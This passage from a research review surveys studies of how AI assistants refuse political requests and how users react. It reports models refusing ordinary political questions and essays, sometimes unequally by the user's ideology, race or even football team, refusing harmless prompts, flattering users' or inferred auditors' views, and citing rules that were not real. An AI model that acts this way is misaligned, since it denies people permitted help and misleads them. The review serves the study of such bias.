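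Government rules can probably produce much larger differences. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models from 2023 and 2025 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations per model. When asked in Chinese, the four models from China refused 10 to 60 percent of the questions, with DeepSeek at about 36 percent. The five American models refused 0 to 2.8 percent.

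The models refused less in English, but Pan and Xu found that language mattered much less than where the model came from. The gap between Chinese and American models also narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics, which makes it hard to attribute the gap to weaker technology or training text alone. Chinese regulations require companies to restrict political content, and Pan and Xu think these rules are an important part of the explanation, though their comparison can't prove it. One Chinese model declined by saying that it could only provide objective information, which a user unaware of the regulations might have taken as a sign of neutrality. The developer's country may matter less on other subjects, since *PowerBench* (2026) detected no effect of country on refusals across 24 models asked to help shift power.

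### How far to trust the graders

Most of these audits used software to detect refusals, and that software can be biased too. Potter and colleagues noticed that their detector was more likely to label a response a refusal if it was about Trump than about Biden, so they replaced the names with "A" and "B" before counting. Without that step, they would have reported some of the detector's bias as the models' bias.

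Plain refusals are fairly easy to classify once an auditor has dealt with such problems. The Oversight Board's classifiers agreed with human reviewers on 97 percent of a test sample. Judging whether two essays are equally good is harder. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgments of even-handedness matched GPT-5's 92 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1's 94 percent of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85 percent of the time. But two models can agree because they make the same mistakes, and the humans' disagreement may reflect real differences of opinion about fairness.

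In an appendix, Anthropic reports that the AI graders disagreed about some evasive responses. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one response was polite but evasive, for instance because it said only that the issue was complex and that people see it differently. Claude marked such pairs as uneven, and the user who received the evasive response might well have agreed. This disagreement affected Llama 4's score the most.

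None of these audits measured what users perceive. Their graders followed written criteria, and those who judged pairs saw both halves of each pair, unlike most users. System Y would get a perfect score on a test for one-sided refusals, but the people it refused could still suspect bias.

Most of these tests sent each request without any history or information about the user, but a model may still infer what kind of person is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found that models usually inferred that the sender of a standard test question was a researcher, pollster or academic, and that this person wanted the answer Democrats prefer. A model that refuses both requests in a pair equally for an apparent researcher might not do so for a user who has revealed their politics.

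## Audits that vary the politics of the user

An auditor can test whether an assistant treats people differently by asking the same question while changing who appears to ask it. Researchers have long tested employers this way, by sending them matching job applications under names that suggest Black or white candidates. In July 2026, Timoneda applied the method to six AI systems in the study of 7,500 scripted conversations.

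### The script and the scoring

In each conversation, a scripted user greets the assistant, explains why a topic is on their mind, gives an opinion over several messages and says thanks. For abortion, there are five versions of this user, from one who wants a total ban to one who wants no restrictions, with an undecided user in the middle. The user then asks, "So should abortion be legal?" and presses twice for a direct answer, whatever the assistant replies. Every user asks the question and presses for an answer in the same words. In another set of conversations, the user asks the question without revealing anything first.

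The other topics were Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza. The pizza question tested whether the systems would agree with users when nothing was at stake. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and user.

Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, labeled the answers. An answer counted as taking a position if the assistant gave any view as its own, even "both sides have real merit." It counted as a refusal if the assistant set out each side's arguments without endorsing any, or said it had no personal views. Two replies that most readers would call equally balanced could therefore get different labels. The judges agreed on 94 percent of the labels, and Timoneda dropped the disputed answers. Both judges were also among the six systems tested, but the main findings on refusals held with either judge alone.

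The check against human coding was more limited. Timoneda hand-scored 700 answers from a pilot with an older GPT model, on a scale from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The judges scored only 145 of them, and 78 percent of those scores were within a point of Timoneda's. They set aside the other 555, nearly all as refusals. Timoneda had given 208 of those a 6 or a 7, slightly in favor of legal abortion. Timoneda generally scored about half a point higher than the judges, which may explain some of that lean. Still, the scores suggest that a reader can see a slant in a reply that an audit records as a refusal.

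### Different behaviour, same average

Timoneda sorts the systems into five types according to whom they answer and whether the answer depends on the user:

- An engager answers most users and moves towards their views.
- A fixed-position system answers most users and tells them all the same thing.
- An abstainer refuses nearly everyone.
- A selective abstainer refuses most users but answers one group much more often than the rest.
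- A conditional engager also refuses most users, but moves towards their views when it does answer.

Many audits report only a system's average position, and they usually score a refusal as 5, the midpoint. The table shows how three hypothetical systems would score on the abortion scale.

| User | Abstainer | Fixed position | Engager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | refuses (5) | 5 | 9 |
| Undecided | refuses (5) | 5 | 5 |
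| Strongly conservative | refuses (5) | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The first system refuses to answer any user, the second gives every user a compromise position, and the third agrees with each user's politics. An auditor who saw only the bottom row would call all three centrist.

Including refusals had a similar effect on the results for the real systems. When DeepSeek took a position on abortion, its answers moved 1.53 points towards the user for each step along the five-step range of users. When Timoneda included its refusals and scored them as 5, the measured movement fell to 0.36 points per step.

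### Who got an answer about abortion

The first column of figures below gives the percentage of each system's answers on abortion that were refusals. The other columns give the percentage of answers to users at each extreme that took a position.

| System | Refused, all users | Took a position: strongly liberal | Took a position: strongly conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 90 | 76 |
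| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76 | 26 | 16 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78 | 31 | 9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85 | 24 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92 | 5 | 35 |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 generally engaged, Gemma generally abstained, and DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok engaged only under some conditions. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Mistral refused conservatives more often than liberals. Grok showed no overall tilt because it answered moderate conservatives more often than moderate liberals.

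Claude was the selective abstainer, and it tilted in the opposite direction. It took a position in 48 of 139 answers to strongly conservative users and refused 97 percent of the time with everyone else. Some of those 48 answers favoured legal abortion and others favoured restrictions, so Claude did not always agree with the user. The strongly conservative user demands a ban with no exceptions, and Claude had already responded to that demand by arguing for exceptions such as rape or ectopic pregnancy. Perhaps Claude took a position because the demand allowed no exceptions, in which case the exact demand mattered more than the user's politics. Timoneda could observe only what the systems did, so the cause remains unknown.

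Pressing Grok for an answer made it more likely to take a position with conservative users, but not with strongly liberal ones. When first asked, it took a position with 34 percent of strongly liberal users, 14 percent of moderate conservatives and 2 percent of strong conservatives. By the second press, the figures were 30, 62 and 32 percent. A conservative who gave up after one reply would have had a very different impression of Grok from one who kept asking.

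The pattern also changed between versions. Timoneda had saved conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026 that used the same script. When pressed a second time, Grok 3 took a position in 56 percent of conversations with strong liberals, 68 percent with moderate liberals, 40 percent with moderate conservatives and 4 percent with strong conservatives. Within five months, the group most likely to get an answer changed from moderate liberals to moderate conservatives. With refusals scored as 5, Grok's average position changed little, from 5.10 to 4.72.

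DeepSeek and Mistral declined about three-quarters of the direct questions, but their replies to the user's earlier messages had increasingly leaned toward the user's politics. After several replies that agreed with them, a user may not take the final refusal as hostile.

### Other topics

A system could behave as one type on abortion and another on other topics. Claude refused 96 percent of the time on Catalan independence, whatever the user's view. Grok took a position in 56 percent of its answers to users who strongly supported Spanish unity and in 5 percent to users who strongly supported independence.

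Refusals were rarer on questions with a settled answer. Every system condemned Nazism, even to a user who thought history had judged the Nazis too harshly. Five of the six always said whether climate change is a serious, human-caused threat. The sixth, Gemma, refused climate sceptics nearly half the time and other users at most 4 percent of the time. It did much the same on vaccine safety. The sceptics may have had the most to gain from a plain answer, and they could easily take a refusal as an admission that the evidence is weak.

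All six systems adapted to the user's taste in pizza. Timoneda takes this as evidence that they hold back on abortion as a matter of policy rather than because they can't take sides.

### Why these refusal rates look so high

This study's refusal rates can't be compared with those from paired-prompt tests, because paired prompts mostly ask for help with a task rather than for the assistant's opinion. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 92 percent of the time in this study, while the previous version refused 3 percent of Anthropic's pairs. An assistant that wrote every tax essay on request but never revealed which side it preferred could have a refusal rate close to 0 percent on a paired test and 100 percent on Timoneda's.

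According to Timoneda, earlier studies that varied the user's politics recorded a refusal only when the model explicitly declined. One of them, *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), found that political refusals were rare across 13 models and never occurred when the user revealed an opinion but no identity.

### Users with a stated ideology and race

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, gave models a short biography of the user and then a survey question on a contentious topic to answer on a five-point scale. The 2,700 biographies varied the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education. Most of the downloadable models refused less than 1 percent of these questions. Three models refused often enough to show a clear difference by ideology, and the table gives the percentage of questions each one refused on the first attempt.

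| Model | Liberal user | Neutral user | Conservative user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2 | 33.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.1 | 7.0 | 13.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.2 | 11.9 | 25.5 |

All three models refused conservatives more often than liberals, but they differed in how they treated users who claimed to be neutral. Llama 3.1, an older model, refused neutral users almost as often as conservatives, so it seems to have been more lenient with liberals rather than stricter with conservatives. Claude Haiku refused neutral users less often than users who stated either ideology.

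Refusal rates also varied with the user's race, and the pattern differed between models. Llama 3.1 refused 43 percent of questions from users described as Indigenous and between 25 and 31 percent from every other group. Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku most often refused users described as white, at rates of 11.9 and 22.0 percent respectively.

In one study, Claude Haiku refused conservatives more often than liberals. In another, Claude Opus took positions more often with strong conservatives. The studies also used different topics and tasks, and one stated the user's ideology while the other conveyed it through the user's opinions. Neither study shows that Claude in general favours one side's users.

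### GPT-3.5 and the football fans

An older study used requests closer to the tax essay. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) simulated users who introduced themselves to GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and asked it to argue for a left-wing or right-wing policy. The table shows the percentage of requests GPT-3.5 refused.

| Request | Liberal user | Conservative user |
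|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 40 | 68 |
| Right-wing | 76 | 44 |

The two users fared about equally overall, with averages of 58 and 56 percent, but each had far more trouble getting the other side's argument than their own. If GPT-3.5 knew their politics, a liberal or conservative who checked it for bias by requesting both essays would usually have found it more helpful to their own side.

The refusal rates are high partly because Li and colleagues kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some users and not for others. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, which were often stereotyped. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so the figures are weak evidence about current assistants.

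The study showed that users may not need to state their politics for GPT-3.5 to treat them differently. It treated self-described fans of the Dallas Cowboys, an American football team with a conservative following, much like declared conservatives. Across the league, fans of teams with more conservative followings tended to get a more "conservative" pattern of refusals (a correlation of 0.42). GPT-3.5 refused Los Angeles Chargers fans more often than fans of any other team, even on subjects unrelated to politics.

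A user's vocabulary can also reveal their politics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that swapping a phrase such as "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants" could change which side of an issue a model supported. They did not report whether wording also affected refusals.

### What users could notice

These studies did not show the responses to real users, so their implications for perceived slant can only be inferred. When Törnberg and Schimmel added a sentence identifying the user as a conservative Republican, six models that had leaned left on most partisan survey questions moved right of centre. A matching sentence about a progressive Democrat changed the answers much less. Conservatives who mention their politics and see only their own conversations may therefore find an assistant more agreeable than the published audits suggest, even if it sometimes refuses them.

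Users could expose unequal treatment by sharing screenshots. Suppose that a strong conservative and a strong liberal each post one of Claude's answers about abortion, and that the rates in Timoneda's study apply. There is a 33 percent chance (0.35 × 0.95) that Claude gave the conservative a position and refused the liberal, and about a 3 percent chance (0.05 × 0.65) of the reverse. In 62 percent of cases Claude would have refused both, and they might reasonably conclude that it treats everyone alike. But people are probably more likely to share the mismatched pairs, since two identical refusals are less interesting.

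A mismatched pair of answers would not necessarily show which side Claude favours. The liberal might complain that Claude takes conservatives more seriously. If the answer given to the conservative supported legal abortion, the conservative might complain that Claude argues only with people on the right. As in the Beirut experiment, both could see the same evidence as hostile to their own side.

Screenshots also tend to leave out earlier messages. In Timoneda's conversations, the final question was identical for every user, and only the earlier messages explained why the answers differed. Li and colleagues point out that ChatGPT can now carry details over from one conversation to the next, so the relevant information might not appear in the conversation at all. If a user opened a new chat to check whether a refusal was personal, the information that caused it might still be affecting the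 answer.

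## Experiments on how people react when an AI refuses

Audits show which requests an assistant refuses, but not how users react. Researchers have studied those reactions through votes, chat logs and controlled experiments, nearly always with requests unrelated to party politics. Most of these studies measured satisfaction, and a user can dislike a refusal without thinking that the assistant favours Democrats or Republicans.

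### Brief denials and diversions

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of four ways to turn down a request: a brief denial with no reason, a factual denial, an opinionated denial, and a diversion to something else. One of its two studies covered requests beyond a model's technical abilities, and the other covered requests that a company's policies ruled out.

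Participants rated the brief denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diversion. The sample was small, about 105 people according to Kireyev's *RAW* (2026). Gemini used this kind of diversion in 2024 when it sent election questions to Google Search, which may have annoyed people less than a bare refusal would have.

### Votes in Chatbot Arena

On the website Chatbot Arena, users send a prompt to two AI models and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these contests in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier, which labelled the rest. A refusal counted as ethical if the model declined for legal, moral or safety reasons, and as technical if it lacked the ability or information to answer. The table shows the percentage of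 contests that each type of response won. Ties were common, so even ordinary answers won far fewer than half.

| Response | All contests | Against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36 | n/a |
| Help with an ethical caveat | 38 | 27 |
| Technical refusal | 16 | 13 |
| Ethical refusal | 8 | 4 |

The gap remained after Pasch controlled for the model, the response's length and its similarity to the prompt. With those controls, an ethical refusal reduced the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.

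Seventy percent of the ethical refusals were responses to prompts that an automated moderation tool did not flag as unsafe, such as light-hearted jokes or questions about cheating in video games. These refusals won 7 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for refusals of flagged prompts. Users were somewhat more forgiving when the request looked dangerous, unlike a request for a tax essay.

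Longer refusals won more often. Among ethical refusals, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher. Long refusals often contain a reason or an alternative, but Pasch did not measure which of the two appealed to voters.

These voters could see another model's answer next to the refusal, which probably made the refusal look worse. It's also unclear from the votes what people objected to. Pasch's ethical category includes plain replies such as "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request" if the request was sensitive, so the penalty is not only for moralising.

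### Who stops talking to the assistant

Kireyev studied users' behaviour instead of their opinions, using logs of conversations with 15 older models. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it. For example, two users sent the same request for a speech in the style of a gangster, and the model refused one and helped the other. Kireyev compared many near-identical prompts to estimate how much a refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message.

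Kireyev obtained 13 reasonably precise estimates, each for one model and one group of users. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, compared with 9.8 points for the version released the following January. For a version released between those two, short refusals reduced the chance by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6, which fits the pattern in the Chatbot Arena votes.

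Users who continued the conversation after a refusal may still have been dissatisfied. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78 percent of the written replies to a refusal repeated or escalated the original request. A company that measured only whether people kept typing would count these exchanges as successes, even when users were arguing with the assistant.

The logs came from research platforms that attract enthusiasts, and Kireyev used only prompts that a moderation tool had rated as at least slightly risky. The logs also don't record users' political parties. A Republican who left after a refusal might have suspected bias, lost interest or gone to another assistant.

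### The same request with a good or bad motive

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested whether people judge a refusal by what the assistant does or by whether the request deserved it. Their 480 American participants each acted out eight short exchanges, producing 3,840 sets of ratings. Each exchange gave the participant a motive for asking. For example, one participant might ask how inflation affects everyday life as an economist writing for a financial literacy programme, while another asked the same question to write a misleading speech for a political group. Some participants saw the assistant help with the harmless requests and refuse the harmful ones, and the rest saw the reverse.

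The researchers prepared five responses to each question. Four resemble the responses to the tax essay described earlier: full help, a bare refusal, a refusal with a reason, and a redirection. The fifth, which they call partial compliance, gives vague, general information with no indication that anything is missing. The table shows average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7, calculated from their published regression results.

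| Response | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency | Ethical appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full help | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 | 5.96 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 | 5.34 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 | 4.51 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 | 4.25 |
| Bare refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 | 3.60 |

Giving a reason for a refusal raised its transparency rating most, by about a point and a half. It raised satisfaction by only about three-quarters of a point, and people who got a reason were still much less satisfied than people who got help. Redirection did no better than a reason on satisfaction and worse on transparency, so the earlier finding that people like diversions may not hold when they can compare them with other responses.

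The type of response explained about 22 percent of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the response, while the user's motive explained only 0.04 percent. The second figure understates the importance of motive because a harmful motive made full help seem less appropriate and refusal seem more appropriate, and these effects largely cancelled out in the average. Whether the response suited the motive explained a further 1.3 percent, but the type of response still explained about 16 times as much.

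In Zheng and colleagues' most detailed regression, a bare refusal scored about 1.1 points lower on ethical appropriateness and about 0.7 points lower on satisfaction when the motive was harmless than when it was harmful. They write that people with harmful motives reacted more negatively to refusals, but they base this on only some of the regression's terms. Adding up all of them gives the opposite result for bare refusals. Someone who wants a tax essay for a class is in a similar position to the participants with harmless motives, but those participants were playing a part and had no real use for the answer.

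Partial compliance was the best-liked alternative to full help, but it could be a poor choice for political requests. An assistant that answered the request for a tax essay with a few vague paragraphs wouldn't be openly refusing, but it would still leave the user without an argument. If the user later saw a detailed essay for the other side, the vague one would look deliberately weakened.

Developers' training methods may discourage partial compliance. Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and used GPT-4o as a sixth judge. The six judges often ranked partial compliance below the other responses, and several gave their highest scores to bare refusals when the user's motive was harmful.

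### Rare and frequent refusals

Most people use an assistant many times, so they judge a refusal against its earlier answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 599 Americans 18 questions each, with prepared answers shown on screen as if an AI were typing them. About as many answers were false as correct. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two refusals each, and another two saw four each. In each pair, one group saw refusals with no explanation, and the other was also told that the system had found too little or conflicting information.

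The table shows average satisfaction with the refusals themselves, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | No reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two refusals in 18 answers | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals in 18 answers | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason clearly helped when refusals were rare, but when they were frequent, the improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Participants who saw four refusals read each of the two reasons twice, which may have made them sound like boilerplate. Even the best score, 1.91, was close to the bottom of the scale.

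Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. So people may prefer an answer they partly distrust to no answer. A developer that used satisfaction ratings to decide how often its assistant should refuse would have an incentive to make it guess instead.

The experiment also tested whether an assistant that sometimes refuses seems more careful when it does answer. Participants rated the answers from refusing systems as no more accurate, and no more confident, than those from a system that never refused. This counts against the idea that a company can make its assistant's political answers more credible by having it decline some questions. It does not settle whether refusals make an assistant look more neutral. The reasons given for refusing in this experiment were also about a lack of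 good information, and a company that stays out of politics on principle would give a different reason.

Refusals did little damage to people's overall opinion of the system. Nahar and colleagues combined 13 ratings, including how trustworthy, competent and likable the system seemed, and found no significant difference between the five groups. People who strongly dislike uncertainty were the exception. They rated the refusing systems about 0.4 points lower on a five-point scale.

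That tolerance may not extend to politics. The researchers deliberately excluded political and religious questions, and participants had little reason to suspect a motive when the system could not answer a question about health or geography.

### How a refusal can blame the user

The experiments compared refusals that gave a reason with refusals that gave none, but reasons differ in where they place responsibility. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorted refusals by the reason given, drawing on research into how people say no to one another. A speaker who says they are unable to help takes responsibility for the refusal, one who cites a rule passes it to an outside authority, and one who objects on moral grounds places it on the person who asked.

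They sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models, which declined 77 percent of the time. The table gives the percentage of those refusals that used each kind of reason, with an invented example of an assistant using that reason to decline the tax essay.

| Reason | Share of refusals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 70 | "I won't write this because it could mislead voters." |
| None | 23 | "I can't help with that." |
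| Company policy | 6 | "My guidelines don't allow one-sided political essays." |
| Inability | 1 | "I don't have enough information about the tax plan." |

Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92 percent of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92 percent of its refusals.

A refusal can also lecture the user about things that have little to do with its main reason for refusing. It may recommend a supposedly fairer approach, such as considering both sides, or recite a general principle, such as that everyone deserves accurate information. Even sympathy can insult people. When Li, Wang and colleagues asked how to injure someone with a knife, one model suggested that the user see a mental health professional. That may be sensible advice there, but a user who wants lower taxes would not welcome concern about their mental health.

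Models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90 percent of their refusals, compared with 0 to 4 percent for models from early 2026. The apologies may not have helped much, since Zappavigna (2025) found in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'* that chatbots' refusals tend to start apologetically and then raise the moral stakes.

An ethical reason seems the most likely to make a political refusal look partisan. Li, Wang and colleagues did not measure users' reactions, though, and models may give other reasons when they refuse harmless requests. An assistant that says an argument for a tax cut would mislead voters has taken a position on the cut, so a supporter could suspect bias without seeing how the assistant treats the other side.

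Users might take less offence if the assistant says it is unable to do the task, since voters in Chatbot Arena punished technical refusals less. However, most users know that an assistant can write an essay, so they would probably think the excuse was false. Citing a policy that applies to both sides avoids judging the user's opinion. But the refusal has to state the policy clearly, as on social platforms, and the policy has to be real, unlike some of the rules that models cited in the Oversight Board's tests.

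### The missing experiment

None of these studies compared how Democrats and Republicans react when an assistant refuses a political request. The Arena votes and chat logs probably include some political prompts, but they don't show the user's party or which side the user thought the assistant favoured.

The experiment outlined earlier would fill the gap. In it, Democrats and Republicans ask for an essay on their own side and get either the essay or a refusal. These studies suggest some improvements. The assistant could also discuss both sides or answer vaguely, as in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. Its refusals would be similar in length but differ in the reason given: none, inability, company policy or ethics. Some participants would get the refusal after a run of helpful answers and others after several earlier refusals, since Nahar and colleagues found that explanations worked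 only when refusals were rare.

Participants should also be able to reply to the refusal. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) treats refusals in mental health conversations as experiences that develop over an exchange. Someone with a political question might likewise change their mind about the assistant after asking why it refused.

Ordinary annoyance could still pass for suspicion of bias. To allow for this, the researchers could ask other participants to request an essay on a harmless subject with no party attached, such as whether cats make better pets than dogs, and refuse some of those too. Everyone would rate the assistant from 1 (favours my side in politics) to 7 (favours the other side). The effect specific to politics would then be:

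*(political refusal − political essay) − (pet refusal − pet essay)*

Suppose the groups' average suspicion ratings were 5.0 after the assistant refused to write a political essay and 4.2 after it wrote one, compared with 4.5 after it refused to write an essay about pets and 4.2 after it wrote one. Refusing raised suspicion by 0.8 points for the political essay and 0.3 points for the pet essay, so only 0.5 points would be due to the political subject. To measure trust, the researchers could check whether people still used the assistant for unrelated tasks a week later.

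Such an experiment would need a large sample. For the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people required in each group is roughly:

*number of groups compared × 7.84 × (standard deviation ÷ size of the effect)²*

If ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a refusal shifted them by 0.3, comparing refusals with essays would require about 780 people, split into two groups. Testing for a 0.3-point difference in that shift between Democrats and Republicans would require four groups of about 780, or more than 3,100 people. That is five times the sample in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, and it doesn't include the additional people needed to test the pet essays or the different reasons.

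The comparison between reasons for refusing would probably be the most useful to developers. If users saw more bias when the AI gave an ethical reason than when it cited a policy that applied to both sides, a company could reduce suspicion by changing the wording. If every refusal raised suspicion by about the same amount, better wording would not be enough, and the company would have to refuse fewer harmless requests.

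## Experiments on how people judge an AI's political answers

Answering political requests instead of refusing them can also make an AI assistant look partisan. Researchers know more about this problem than about refusals, because they have shown thousands of people what AI models write about politics and asked them which side it favours.

### The perceived-slant study

In the largest of these experiments, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. The topics included school vouchers, birthright citizenship, transgender rights and the death penalty (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). The researchers then showed people the answers in pairs and asked them to judge the slant. 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations, or about 18 each (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard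 shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

Raters saw the answers without model names, so a Republican who distrusts OpenAI could not rate its answers lower for that reason. The ratings therefore reflect only the text, whereas real users also react to the company's reputation.

Hall explains the scoring in Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture*. Each participant said whether an answer was slanted and, if so, in which direction, and the researchers averaged these judgements for each model. They did not compare the answers with a correct one, because they think contested political questions have none. In a simplified version, a judgement *r* counts as -1 for a lean to the left, 0 for no slant and +1 for a lean to the right. With *n* judgements:

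*perceived slant = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) ÷ n*

If 50 of 100 readers think an answer leans left, 40 see no slant and 10 think it leans right, the score is -0.4. A score of zero could mean that nobody saw a slant, or that 50 Republicans thought the answer leaned left and 50 Democrats thought it leaned right. The second case would be the hostile media effect, and it would not show up in the average, so the results for each party matter more than the overall score.

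### What each party saw

Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed on which way the answers leaned. On 18 of the 30 questions, participants from both parties thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. They saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw one in the models of seven.

Many Democrats in this study said the answers favoured their own side, unlike the partisans in the Beirut experiment. Partisanship still affected how much slant people saw, but it can't explain why Democrats saw any. The result also differs from Pew's 2024 survey, in which most Democrats did not think technology companies favoured liberals. People may notice a lean in a particular text without attributing it to the company behind it.

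OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, which people rated the most neutral. xAI's models came second, although its owner, Elon Musk, promotes them as unbiased. When the researchers repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025, readers rated xAI's Grok the most left-leaning, and Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable lean. Democrats still saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models shown in Free Systems' comparison by party. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the rankings are mostly of historical interest, but the agreement between the parties is probably more durable.

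The study also found that AI models are poor at predicting whether a person will see another model's answer as biased. Developers' tests of even-handedness rely on AI graders, so a model could score well on them and still look slanted to its users.

### Asking the models to be neutral

In one rated answer on the death penalty, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition on the grounds that execution allows no second chance, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Readers thought this answer leaned left and that an answer from Amazon's Nova model leaned fairly far right. A Google model told to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that American states remain divided.

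The researchers tested this kind of instruction by prompting the models to take a neutral stance. The models then expressed more ambivalence and used words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides" more often. Readers saw less slant in the new answers, and the drop was especially large among Republicans. Readers also rated the answers as higher in quality and were more inclined to trust them. Republicans said they were modestly more interested in using the models in future.

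Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that they or others had judged unslanted. Partisans rated answers that favoured their own side more highly than other people did, but they rated unslanted answers higher still. On its own, this is weaker evidence than the test of the neutrality prompt, since readers may call an answer unslanted because they like it. The prompt test avoids much of this problem because the researchers, not the readers, determined which answers were meant to be neutral.

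Hall does not think neutrality suits every question. The study focused on disputes about values, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do. If the evidence overwhelmingly favours one answer, a balanced reply can mislead. For example, in February 2024, Gemini declined to say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweeting had done more harm to society, and Google quickly changed that response. Harrison reports that the researchers planned to test questions with clear factual answers next, and that Hall thought people might see even a plain statement of facts as biased. Hall also warned that a neutral stance could favour the status quo.

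Neither published account describes any of the rated answers as a refusal or scores refusals separately. The experiment compared answers given with and without the neutrality prompt. If a few models did decline some questions, readers might have rated those replies as unslanted because they contained no argument, which would have made the models look more neutral than their other answers were. The Google answer on the death penalty, at least, was neutral because it discussed the arguments.

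The questions also had no political lean. Someone who asks for an essay in favour of a tax cut does not want both sides, so an answer written under the neutrality prompt might disappoint them even if it satisfies a reader judging the text.

### What a warning about bias costs

The perceived-slant study linked neutrality to trust and interest. DiGiuseppe and Robison examined whether believing an AI is biased makes it less persuasive. In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each of the 2,144 participants discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers told the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence.

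Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens:

- A blank waiting screen.
- A general warning that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts.
- A warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party the participant opposed.
- The same partisan warning, with added details about Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI.

The added details were all true. Republicans read about Altman's donations to Democrats and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read about his $1 million gift to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw one of him with Trump. A critic could therefore make the same company look hostile to either party by choosing which true facts to mention.

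Without a warning, the conversation reduced agreement with the mistaken belief by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger partisan warning, the reduction was 0.86 points. The proportion of the persuasive effect that was lost is:

*1 − (0.86 ÷ 1.20) = 0.28, or 28 percent*

The margin of error for the stronger warning's effect runs from 16 to 40 percent. The shorter partisan warning reduced persuasion by 23 percent, which is too close to the stronger warning's effect to say that the details about Altman mattered. The share of participants who completely changed their minds also fell, from 34.4 percent with no warning to 22.1 percent with the stronger one.

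The general warning had almost no effect. People seem to have been willing to listen to a chatbot that might have unspecified flaws, but less willing once they heard that it favoured their opponents. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans or between strong and weak partisans. The hostile media effect would suggest a larger reaction among committed partisans, but that theory concerns bias people detect for themselves, and here the researchers told them about it.

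Participants who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more during the conversation. Afterwards, they were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again, by about 0.2 standard deviations, and their general trust in chatbots fell slightly, by about 0.1 standard deviations. The AI's reduced persuasiveness is not necessarily bad for users, since some resistance to a system instructed to change their minds may be sensible.

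ChatGPT took part in every conversation, and the researchers created the suspicion with a written warning, so these results do not show that a refusal has the same effect. A refusal could do similar damage only if users took it as a sign that the assistant opposed their party, which the experiment did not test. Users might suspect bias only faintly or not at all, and those who did suspect it might leave instead of arguing, because a refusal gives them less to argue with. The experiment does suggest what a company could lose if people conclude from its refusals that it has taken a side.

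### Agreement, disagreement and balance

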